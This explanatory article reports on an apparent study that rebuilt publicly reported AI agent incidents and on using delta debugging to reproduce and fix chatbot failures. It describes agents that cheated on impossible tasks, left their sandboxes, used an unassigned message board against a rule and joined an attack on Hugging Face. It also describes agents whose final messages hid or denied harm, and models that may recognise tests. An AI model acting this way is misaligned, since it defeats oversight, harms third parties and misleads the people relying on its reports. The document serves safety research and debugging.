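ROGUE-AI tests about a hundred claims, and some would pass by chance, so Wang and colleagues correct the probabilities for the number of tests. They call a claim "supported" if its corrected probability is below 0.05, and "suggestive" if the probability is 0.05 or higher but at least one incident run caused harm.

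### How often the models repeated the harm

ROGUE-AI collected 253 reports from January 2025 to October 2026, with AI agents doing most of the finding and checking. According to one headline, an AI agent had deleted a season of a Swedish television series, but the broadcaster's investigation found human error. Removing cases like this, and those where the agent's own choice had not caused the harm, left 199 eligible incidents. ROGUE-AI rebuilt 96 of them in 108 versions, at a cost of $3.28 each, including the runs with all five models.

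| Model | Incident runs with harm | Control runs with harm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 0% |

The zeros are rounded. GPT-5.6-luna, for instance, caused harm in 1 of 549 control runs. On 63 of the rebuilds, a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused harm in 12% of incident runs, compared with 15% to 35% for the five older models. Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies on 30 others, so the comparison leaves out many cases that the filter flagged as risky.

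The circumstances mattered much more than the model. Differences between rebuilds accounted for 75% of the variation in harm rates, and differences between the five models for 2%. All five models caused harm in 18 of the rebuilds, and none did in 51. To see whether three runs per model were enough, Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5.6-luna another 30 times on each of 15 rebuilds. Harm recurred in every rebuild where it had occurred before, and in none of the others. The rates were less stable. In one rebuild, the model caused harm in 1 of the first 3 runs and 12 of the next 30.

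### What the 89% counts

Wang and colleagues report that ROGUE-AI reproduced the harm in 89% of its rebuilds. The full breakdown shows that this standard for reproduction is looser than statistical support from the five main models.

| Outcome | Rebuilds |
|---|---|
| Supported with the five main models | 32 |
| Suggestive with the five main models | 23 |
| Harm with the five main models, but no completed control run | 2 |
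| Harm only with an older or weaker model | 23 |
| Harm only after changes to the rebuild | 16 |
| No harm with any model | 12 |

The first five rows add up to 96 of 108 rebuilds, or 89%. The five main models account for 57 of these, or 53% of all rebuilds, and only 30% of all are statistically supported by their runs. A rebuild counts as reproduced if a single incident run ends in harm. If the task alone led to harm in 1% of runs, there would be a 14% chance of at least one harmful run in 15. Most controls had no harmful runs, so the task alone probably explains few of the successes, but the possibility is a reason not to treat one harmful run as confirmation.

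The other 39 successes came from a repair process that started with the 51 rebuilds in which the main models had caused no harm. AI agents read the transcripts to decide whether the model or the rebuild had prevented the harm. If the model seemed to be the reason, older or weaker models ran the same rebuild. This reproduced the harm in 23 cases, including a $441,000 cryptocurrency transfer that Llama-3.1-8B repeated. Wang and colleagues conclude that these reports describe mistakes that current models no longer make. That seems plausible, although a small model may make the same mistake for a different reason than the original agent did.

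If the rebuild seemed to be at fault, the builder changed it. Three rebuilds reproduced the harm once the agent had more turns. Eleven others lacked a product detail that the report had left out, such as whether the interface displays images in the agent's replies, and eight of them reproduced the harm once it was added. The builder made the same changes to the control, so a change that made the harm easier in general should have had that effect in both versions. For five of the changed rebuilds, GPT-4.1-mini caused harm in 5 to 10 of 10 incident runs and in none of 100 control runs.

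### The twelve that never reproduced

Seven of the remaining 12 involved destructive commands or cloud systems. Their reports included the harmful command but little of what came before it, so the builder had to guess the earlier conversation and tool outputs. In the other five, no model took the reported step. Three of these came from model evaluations, and nothing in the rebuilt tasks gave the agent a reason to leave its sandbox. The last two involved hidden instructions in material the agent read, and Claude Haiku 4.5 recognized these as attacks and refused.

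These results don't show that the reports are false. No harm in 15 runs means the harm rate in that rebuild is probably below about 20%, and no harm in 30 runs means it is probably below 11%.

### A partial rebuild of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests in which tens of thousands of agents worked in sandboxes meant to be isolated. Some agents had an impossible task and, while looking for a way to cheat, noticed agents in other sandboxes. One of them opened a message board. About 1,200 agents used the board, and 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

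The attack depended on weaknesses in OpenAI's own systems, which an offline sandbox can't copy. Wang and colleagues therefore rebuilt only the first step, in which agents that can't finish a task start using a channel nobody assigned to them. They ran 70 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents at once and made the task impossible for half of them by sending their decryption keys to other agents. A line in a configuration file listed a message board, and no rule forbade using it. In the control, that line listed a read-only copy of some data instead, though the board was still running.

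Eleven of the 35 agents without a key posted a request on the board, the first after about a minute. None of the 70 control agents did. The exact test gives a probability of 0.0003, which overstates the certainty because agents that read one another's posts are not independent. In separate runs with a rule against messaging other agents, 39 of 50 agents without a key posted anyway. Those runs also included a sentence about scoring that isn't in the original report, so it isn't clear what effect the rule would have had without that sentence.

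The coordination went no further, because none of the agents holding the keys opened the board. The rebuild therefore supports an explanation of how the agents began to communicate, but provides no evidence about why hundreds of them went on to attack another company.

### Checking the results in real products

All the rebuilds use the same simple harness. Real products have their own system prompts, tools and rules for when to stop, so their agents might behave differently. To check, Wang and colleagues ran ten of the rebuilds in OpenAI's Codex CLI (with GPT-5.6-sol) and Anthropic's Claude Code (with Claude Sonnet 4.6). Both ran without a person to approve their actions.

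Both products repeated only one of the ten incidents, and they repeated it in all three runs. In that incident, Apple's iCloud had moved the contents of a user's files online and left empty placeholders on the disk. The agent copied the placeholders and deleted the originals. Neither product caused harm in 27 runs of the other nine. In the Replit rebuild, both asked for permission because of the code freeze.

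In the simple harness, the same two models had caused harm in 3 and 4 of 30 runs, compared with 3 of 30 in each product. The harness therefore seems to give results similar to the products' for these ten incidents. But all ten involve destructive commands. The highest harm rates were in another category, where the agent installs a malicious or altered component, and nobody has checked those results in the products.

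### Finding out why the agents did it

The comparison with the control shows that the hazard matters, but not why the agent failed to avoid it. Wang and colleagues changed one thing at a time in the 7 to 11 incidents that each model had repeated most reliably. The notes in this table appeared after every tool output.

| Change | Runs with harm, across the five models |
|---|---|
| None | 85% to 98% |
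| A note unrelated to the hazard | 83% to 98% |
| A note naming the hazard | 58% to 82% |
| A note of the same length as the unrelated one, naming the hazard and its consequence | 2.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, up to 62% for the others |
| The existing rule repeated in the user's message | 67% to 80% |
| A safe way to do the task, not mentioned | 67% to 100% |
| A safe way to do the task, named in the task | 17% to 60% |

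The unrelated note is a control for the other two, since any added text might change what a model does. In the Replit rebuild, the most effective note stated that the tests delete the production database. The results suggest that the agents mostly didn't connect the step they were taking with the damage it would do. The transcripts of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also suggest this. In 64 of the two models' 164 harmful runs, the agent had already read a tool output that revealed the hazard but never mentioned the hazard before acting.

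The researchers also resampled 208 harmful runs from the first harmful step. In 118 of them, at least one edit to the context removed most of the harm. The most common causes were a task that asked for the harmful step (63 runs) and an agent that had never seen the hazard (53 runs). But in 22 of its 49 harmful runs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash saw the hazard and went ahead anyway.

Safeguards outside the model worked better than most of the notes. When a simulated user had to confirm actions, none of the models caused harm. But GPT-5.6-luna then finished only 7 of 27 tasks, compared with 94 of 234 without any safeguard. The other four models finished a larger share of tasks with confirmation, although the figures with and without confirmation cover different sets of incidents.

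### What the reports leave out

The incident reports rarely give the model and its version, the system prompt, the conversation before the failure, or the tool output just before the harmful action. Reporting forms leave most of these details optional. A rebuild therefore tests whether the incident can happen with today's models, not whether the original model would repeat it.

An agent's own account is a poor substitute. The final message left out or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful runs by Gemini 3.5 Flash (57%) and in 18 of 49 by GPT-5.6-luna (37%). If the pharmacy's chatbot did the same, a customer might not know that it had canceled the prescription.

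### The repair process as a search

ROGUE-AI's repair process resembles EvoCrash's search, since both change a candidate until it produces the reported failure. But ROGUE-AI improves one rebuild at a time instead of breeding from a population, and it uses an AI agent's diagnosis instead of a numerical fitness function. If every run ends without harm, a score based on the harm rate can't guide the next change, but a transcript might show that the agent ran out of turns two steps before the deletion. The diagnosis can be wrong in ways that EvoCrash's distance measure can't, though the next runs will usually reveal the mistake.

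EvoCrash accepts any test that crashes in the right place, even if the bad value could never occur in the real program. A builder that may edit a whole environment has much more freedom. It could add a deadline, a threatening boss or a hint, and produce the harm for a reason unrelated to the incident. Wang and colleagues therefore allow only three kinds of repair: removing something that isn't in the report, giving the agent more turns, or restoring a detail from the report. Adding the product details that 11 reports left out fits this rule only loosely, and those rebuilds depend more on the builder's judgment.

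Other safeguards apply before the first run. No agent reviews its own work, and a build fails if it contains a rule, pressure or prohibition that is not on the claim card. When the researchers planted 80 such sentences, this check caught 66. Four finished rebuilds contained a sentence about scoring or a deadline that was not in the report. With that sentence removed, all four still led to harm at about the same rate, in 27 of 57 runs compared with 27 of 59 before.

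The reviews and checks also tend to be too strict. In a trial with 26 builds, they rejected all 8 faulty ones but also 11 of the 18 sound ones. Rejecting sound builds wastes some work, but in a search for causes, that is better than accepting invented causes.

### How much depends on the builder

Wang and colleagues had a second model, GPT-5.6-sol, rebuild 11 incidents without seeing the first versions. Gemini 3.5 Flash then caused harm in 11 of 30 incident runs, compared with 11 of 33 with the original builds, and caused none in the controls for either set. The overall rates are close, but for only 6 of the 11 incidents did the harm recur in both versions or in neither. If each version reproduced about half of the incidents, chance alone would produce five or six such matches. Some of the mismatches are probably also due to chance, because each incident had only three runs. Even so, a single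 rebuild is weak evidence about a single report, and an investigator should have at least two made independently.

Wang and colleagues list further limits. Public reports over-represent the kinds of incidents people like to write about. When a report gives no mechanism, the builder has to reconstruct one. Seven of the rebuilds that led to harm, including five classed as "supported", had no control that differed from the incident version only in the hazard, so part of the effect may come from something else. The models may also have read about the incidents during training. However, when three models were given the opening of each rebuild, they named the right incident for only 12 of the 108, and those 12 had a similar success rate to the rest.

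The method also favors failures that are common once the circumstances are right. Only 14 of the 208 harmful runs were rare slips that the same model seldom repeated from the same point. This doesn't show that rare slips are unusual in real use, because three runs would catch a failure with a 1% chance only about 3% of the time. If the outdated leaflet made the pharmacy's chatbot cancel tablets in a third of conversations, 15 runs in each version would probably reveal the effect. But if the leaflet raised the rate from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000, both versions would almost certainly show no harm.

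## Shrinking the input, checking the cause and testing the fix

Suppose the pharmacy's search has found eight turns, each a customer message and a reply. When the two messages from the screenshot follow these turns, the model gives the dangerous advice in 20% of runs. The staff can now find out which turns matter, check whether the cause is the same as in the customer's conversation, and test whether a fix works.

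### Delta debugging on an ordinary program

A shorter failing input contains fewer possible causes. It can also cover several reports that differ only in irrelevant details. In July 1999, Mozilla had more than 370 open bug reports that nobody had simplified, and it offered volunteers a T-shirt for simplifying twenty. Delta debugging, which Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, describe in full, automates this work. Their algorithm, ddmin, goes as follows:

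1. Split the input into two parts and test each part alone. If one still shows the failure, keep only that part and start again.
2. Otherwise, leave out one part at a time and test the rest. If the rest still shows the failure, keep it and continue with the remaining parts.
3. If nothing has worked, split the input into twice as many parts and repeat.
4. Stop when every part is a single element and leaving out any one of them makes the failure disappear.

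Zeller's *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, an earlier version of the paper, works through the example of an eight-element input that crashes a program only if it contains elements 1, 7 and 8.

| Step | New tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Halves | 1234, 5678 | No crash |
| Quarters | 12, 34, 56, 78 | No crash |
| Leave out a quarter | 345678, 125678 | The second crashes, so 3 and 4 go |
| Leave out another pair | 1278 | Crashes, so 5 and 6 go |
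| Single elements | 1, 2, 7, 8 | No crash |
| Leave out one element | 278, 178 | The second crashes, so 2 goes |
| Leave out one of the last three | 18, 17 | No crash, so 178 is the result |

This takes 17 different tests (19 by the paper's count, which includes two repeats). The result is "1-minimal", meaning that removing any single element makes the failure disappear, although removing two at once might still preserve it. In the worst case, ddmin needs *n*² + 3*n* tests for *n* elements, but it usually needs far fewer. For one Mozilla crash, it cut 95 user actions to 3 in 82 runs, and a web page from 896 lines to one in 57 runs.

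### The same algorithm on a conversation

Suppose that turns 1 to 6 of the pharmacy's eight turns concern the delivery and the bill, turn 7 mentions dizziness and turn 8 names the tablets. The chatbot gives the advice only if the conversation includes turns 7 and 8 and begins with something other than medicine. Turns 5 to 8 are then enough to produce the advice, and ddmin reduces them to turns 6, 7 and 8. This takes 11 trials.

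Each trial now needs several runs. If a shortened conversation still fails 20% of the time, 14 runs give a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, so the 11 trials take at most 154 runs. Missing a failure does limited harm, because ddmin then only keeps a turn it could have dropped.

Dropping a turn that matters is a more serious error. Fourteen runs can show whether a shortened conversation still fails, but not whether it fails as often. If ddmin removes a turn and the failure rate falls from 20% to 5%, 14 runs still have a 51% chance of including at least one failure, in which case ddmin would accept the shortened conversation. Several such steps could leave a conversation that hardly ever fails. A stricter rule is to run each candidate 50 times and accept it only if it fails at least five times. This rule accepts a candidate with the original 20% rate 98% of the time, one at 5%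 about 10% of the time, and one at 1% almost never. The 11 trials then take 550 runs, which cost $5.50 at one cent each.

### Work on shrinking prompts

*DDOR* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies ddmin to harmless prompts that models wrongly refuse. It removes sentences first and then words, while a judge model checks whether the answer is still a refusal. It reduced "How do I kill a python process running in the background?" to "kill". It needed about 14 calls per prompt, because it set the temperature to zero and ran each trial once. If a failure occurred in only 20% of runs, running each trial once would miss four out of five valid removals.

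Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (*How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, 2026) shortened the worked example in a prompt for six open models, removing 65% of its characters on average while the models kept giving the required output. Their tool repeats each successful trial and counts it as "unresolved" if the second result differs. This check suits an output that should appear every time, but a conversation that fails 20% of the time would fail twice in a row only 4% of the time. Even with this check, two of the six models did not fully match the original output when the researchers ran the shortened prompts ten more times at temperature zero.

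*SkillReducer* (2026) applies ddmin to the descriptions an agent uses to choose a skill, and *TRIM* (2026) uses the record of an agent's work to trim its code changes. Neither shortens a failing run. *DoVer* (2025) works on failing runs of several cooperating agents, but instead of shortening a run, it makes a minimal edit and reruns it to test a suspected cause.

### Inputs that shrink into nonsense

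Shortening an input may remove its meaning without changing the model's output. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the word that mattered least to a model's prediction. One model answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a short passage. After they cut the question to "did", the model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. People scored 31.7 out of 100 on such shortened questions, compared with 80.6 on the originals. Feng and colleagues argue that the models stayed confident because they were never trained to give low confidence on meaningless input.

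Image classifiers have the same weakness. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) found that some stayed confident with 95% of the picture hidden. Those networks are older and more specialized than a chatbot, but *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (Wang, Hu and Bing, 2025) found a similar effect in language models, where example prompts pruned into apparent gibberish worked at least as well as carefully optimized ones.

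If the pharmacy shortened its conversation word by word, it might be left with a few stray words that no customer would write. Removing whole turns mostly avoids this. The staff should also keep the full eight turns, because the short version may trigger a different failure.

### Same advice, different cause

Ddmin accepts any input that passes the failure check, whatever the reason for the failure. Zeller crashed a text formatter by feeding it 1,000 random characters. When the check accepted any crash, ddmin cut the input to two or three characters. When the check also required the same call stack, between 55 and 60 characters remained, so the shorter input had triggered a different crash. *Mitigating and exploiting test reduction slippage* calls this switch to a different bug "slippage". Slippage can replace a serious new bug with a trivial known one, though it occasionally uncovers an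 unnoticed bug.

A chatbot's answer has no call stack, and similar wording is a poor substitute for one. In *Prompt Minimization*, Juston, Karim and colleagues (2026) judged shortened prompts only by how close the new output was in meaning to the old one. One of their methods cut prompts to 4% of their original length with an average similarity of 0.89 out of 1. But they warn that such scores can miss nuances, and that a prompt which reproduces one output may not work on slightly different tasks.

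A better test is to change the suspected cause and see whether the failure rate moves, as a matched control does for a rebuilt incident. Suppose the pharmacy has two conversations that end in nearly the same advice. Conversation X starts with the late delivery, so the software never adds its medicine rules to the prompt. Conversation Y starts with a question about medicine, so the rules are there, but the software looks up an outdated leaflet. The staff might get these invented results from 200 runs per cell:

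| Change | Conversation X | Conversation Y |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 21% |
| Add the medicine rules | 1% | 19% |
| Replace the leaflet | 20% | 0% |

The answers look alike, but their causes are clearly different. To find out which affected the customer, the staff can make the same changes to the original context, if they have it. Otherwise they can check the software's records for the topic it had stored and the leaflets it retrieved. The customer began with the delivery, which points to X, but the leaflet may have contributed too.

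The staff should also make the change in the full conversation, since a short version can mislead them about what else contributes to the output. Zhou and colleagues reworded only the trigger they had found and left the rest of the original prompt unchanged. This ended 52% of the wrong refusals on one set of prompts and 86% on another. In some of the remaining cases, the trigger and something else in the prompt were probably each enough to cause a refusal.

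Reading a transcript is a less reliable way to find the cause of a failure than changing the transcript and rerunning the model. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted coding agents from successive steps of 107 failed runs to estimate the chance of success from each step. Four leading models had separately read the runs and marked the first mistake. The chance of success did not drop at 66% of the marked steps, and only 7 of 188 answers matched the decisive step.

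### Measuring whether the fix works

Suppose the staff change the software to check the topic of every message, then run the eight-turn conversation 14 times without a failure. They can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is now below 19%, which barely rules out the old rate of 20%. With more runs, the bound after *n* clean runs is about 3/*n*, so 300 clean runs lower it to 1% and 3,000 to 0.1%. If the failure check catches only 80% of real failures, the bound rises to about 3/(0.8*n*).

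Many fixes reduce a failure without eliminating it. The staff then have to compare the rates before and after, *p*₁ and *p*₂. To have an 80% chance (the test's "power") of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, they need about this many runs of each version:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

| Rate before and after the fix | Runs of each version |
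|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | About 200 |
| 2% and 1% | About 2,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000 | About 470,000 |

All three fixes halve the failure rate, but the last takes over two thousand times as many runs to confirm as the first. This difference is the main practical reason to search for a context in which the model fails often. The staff should set the number of runs in advance, because stopping as soon as the result looks good makes a useless fix more likely to pass.

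### Fixes that cover only the tested wording

A fix can pass this test and still fail most customers. Suppose the pharmacy instead adds a rule to the system prompt against telling anyone to stop "blood pressure tablets". The model no longer gives the advice in the tested conversation, but it might still give it to a customer who writes "my water pills".

Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording can change a failure's probability by orders of magnitude, so the pharmacy should measure the failure rate across similar conversations that vary the medicines, symptoms, phrasing and order of topics. The 3/*n* bound applies to wordings as well as runs. If 30 randomly chosen rewordings never fail, up to about 10% of all such rewordings could still trigger the failure, no matter how many times the staff run each of the 30. For a fixed total number of runs, it is therefore usually better to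 test many rewordings a few times each. Whoever writes the fix should not see all the rewordings used to test it.

The evidence on how much of a failure fixes remove is mixed. On the longer of Zhou and colleagues' two sets of prompts, rewording the trigger ended 52% of the wrong refusals, while rewriting the whole prompt ended 64%. On the shorter prompts, rewording the trigger did slightly better, with 86% against 83%. Both fixes changed the prompts and left the models as they were. Feng and colleagues instead retrained their models on many examples of the failure, teaching them to be unsure about shortened inputs. This made the failure less extreme but did not remove it. Before retraining, questions could be cut to an average of 2.3 words before the answer changed, and afterwards to 5.0. On two other tasks, the figures rose only from 1.5 to 2.2 and from 2.3 to 2.9.

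Shortening the input too early may encourage narrow fixes. In *SEDCoT* (2026), a language model translates old COBOL programs and repairs the result. The model gets the full failing input in the first rounds and the reduced one only in the last. According to the paper, a minimal input can steer the model toward an overly specific repair, particularly when the check records only pass or fail.

A fix can also be too broad. If the chatbot refused every question about medicine, its rate of dangerous advice would fall to zero, so the staff also need to test it on questions it should answer. Zhou and colleagues describe an earlier method that reduced wrong refusals by weakening the signals for refusal inside a model, but the model also began to answer harmful requests.

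Finally, a model may pass because it recognizes the test, especially if its developer has trained it on the stored conversation. The newer Claude models behaved better in simulations, but this is hard to interpret because either better training or suspicion of a test could explain it. The pharmacy can compare the rate of harmful outputs on the stored conversation with the rates on newly written ones and in live traffic. If the rate falls to zero on the stored conversation but only by half on the others, the model has probably learned the test.

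### What to store, and when to retire it

Once the fix works, the reproduction can become a regression test, which the staff repeat after every change. A usable record might look like this:

| Part | The pharmacy's entry |
|---|---|
| Context | The full and shortened conversations, 300 rewordings, the system prompt and the leaflets |
| Model and settings | The exact model version, temperature and length limit, with a new seed for every run |
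| Failure check | The judge model's version, instructions, threshold and measured error rates |
| Cause | The change that stopped the failure, with the rates before and after |
| Expected rate over the rewordings | 20% without the fix, 0.1% with it |
| Pass rule | One run per rewording; investigate if three or more fail |

The pass rule has to allow for chance. At a true failure rate of 0.1%, at least one of 300 runs will fail 26% of the time, so a rule that allowed no failures would often raise a false alarm. A rule that failed the test at three or more failures would raise a false alarm only 0.4% of the time, and would detect a rise to 2% with 94% probability.

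Chawla and Koul suggest recording an agent's run again if new code makes a different number of calls than the recorded run did, since the old recording no longer matches the code.

The test may keep passing on a new model but no longer show that the fix works, because the new model might not produce the failure even without the fix. To check, the staff should run the test on the new model with the fix switched off. If the failure appears, the test is still useful.

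But the new model may have the same weakness with a slightly different trigger. Alfageeh and colleagues tried each model's shortened prompt on the other five. At temperature zero, 22 of the 30 combinations gave usable output, and only 8 fully matched the original output. The longer prompts generally transferred better. So the pharmacy should try the full conversation and its rewordings on the new model, and run a short new search around them, before retiring the test.
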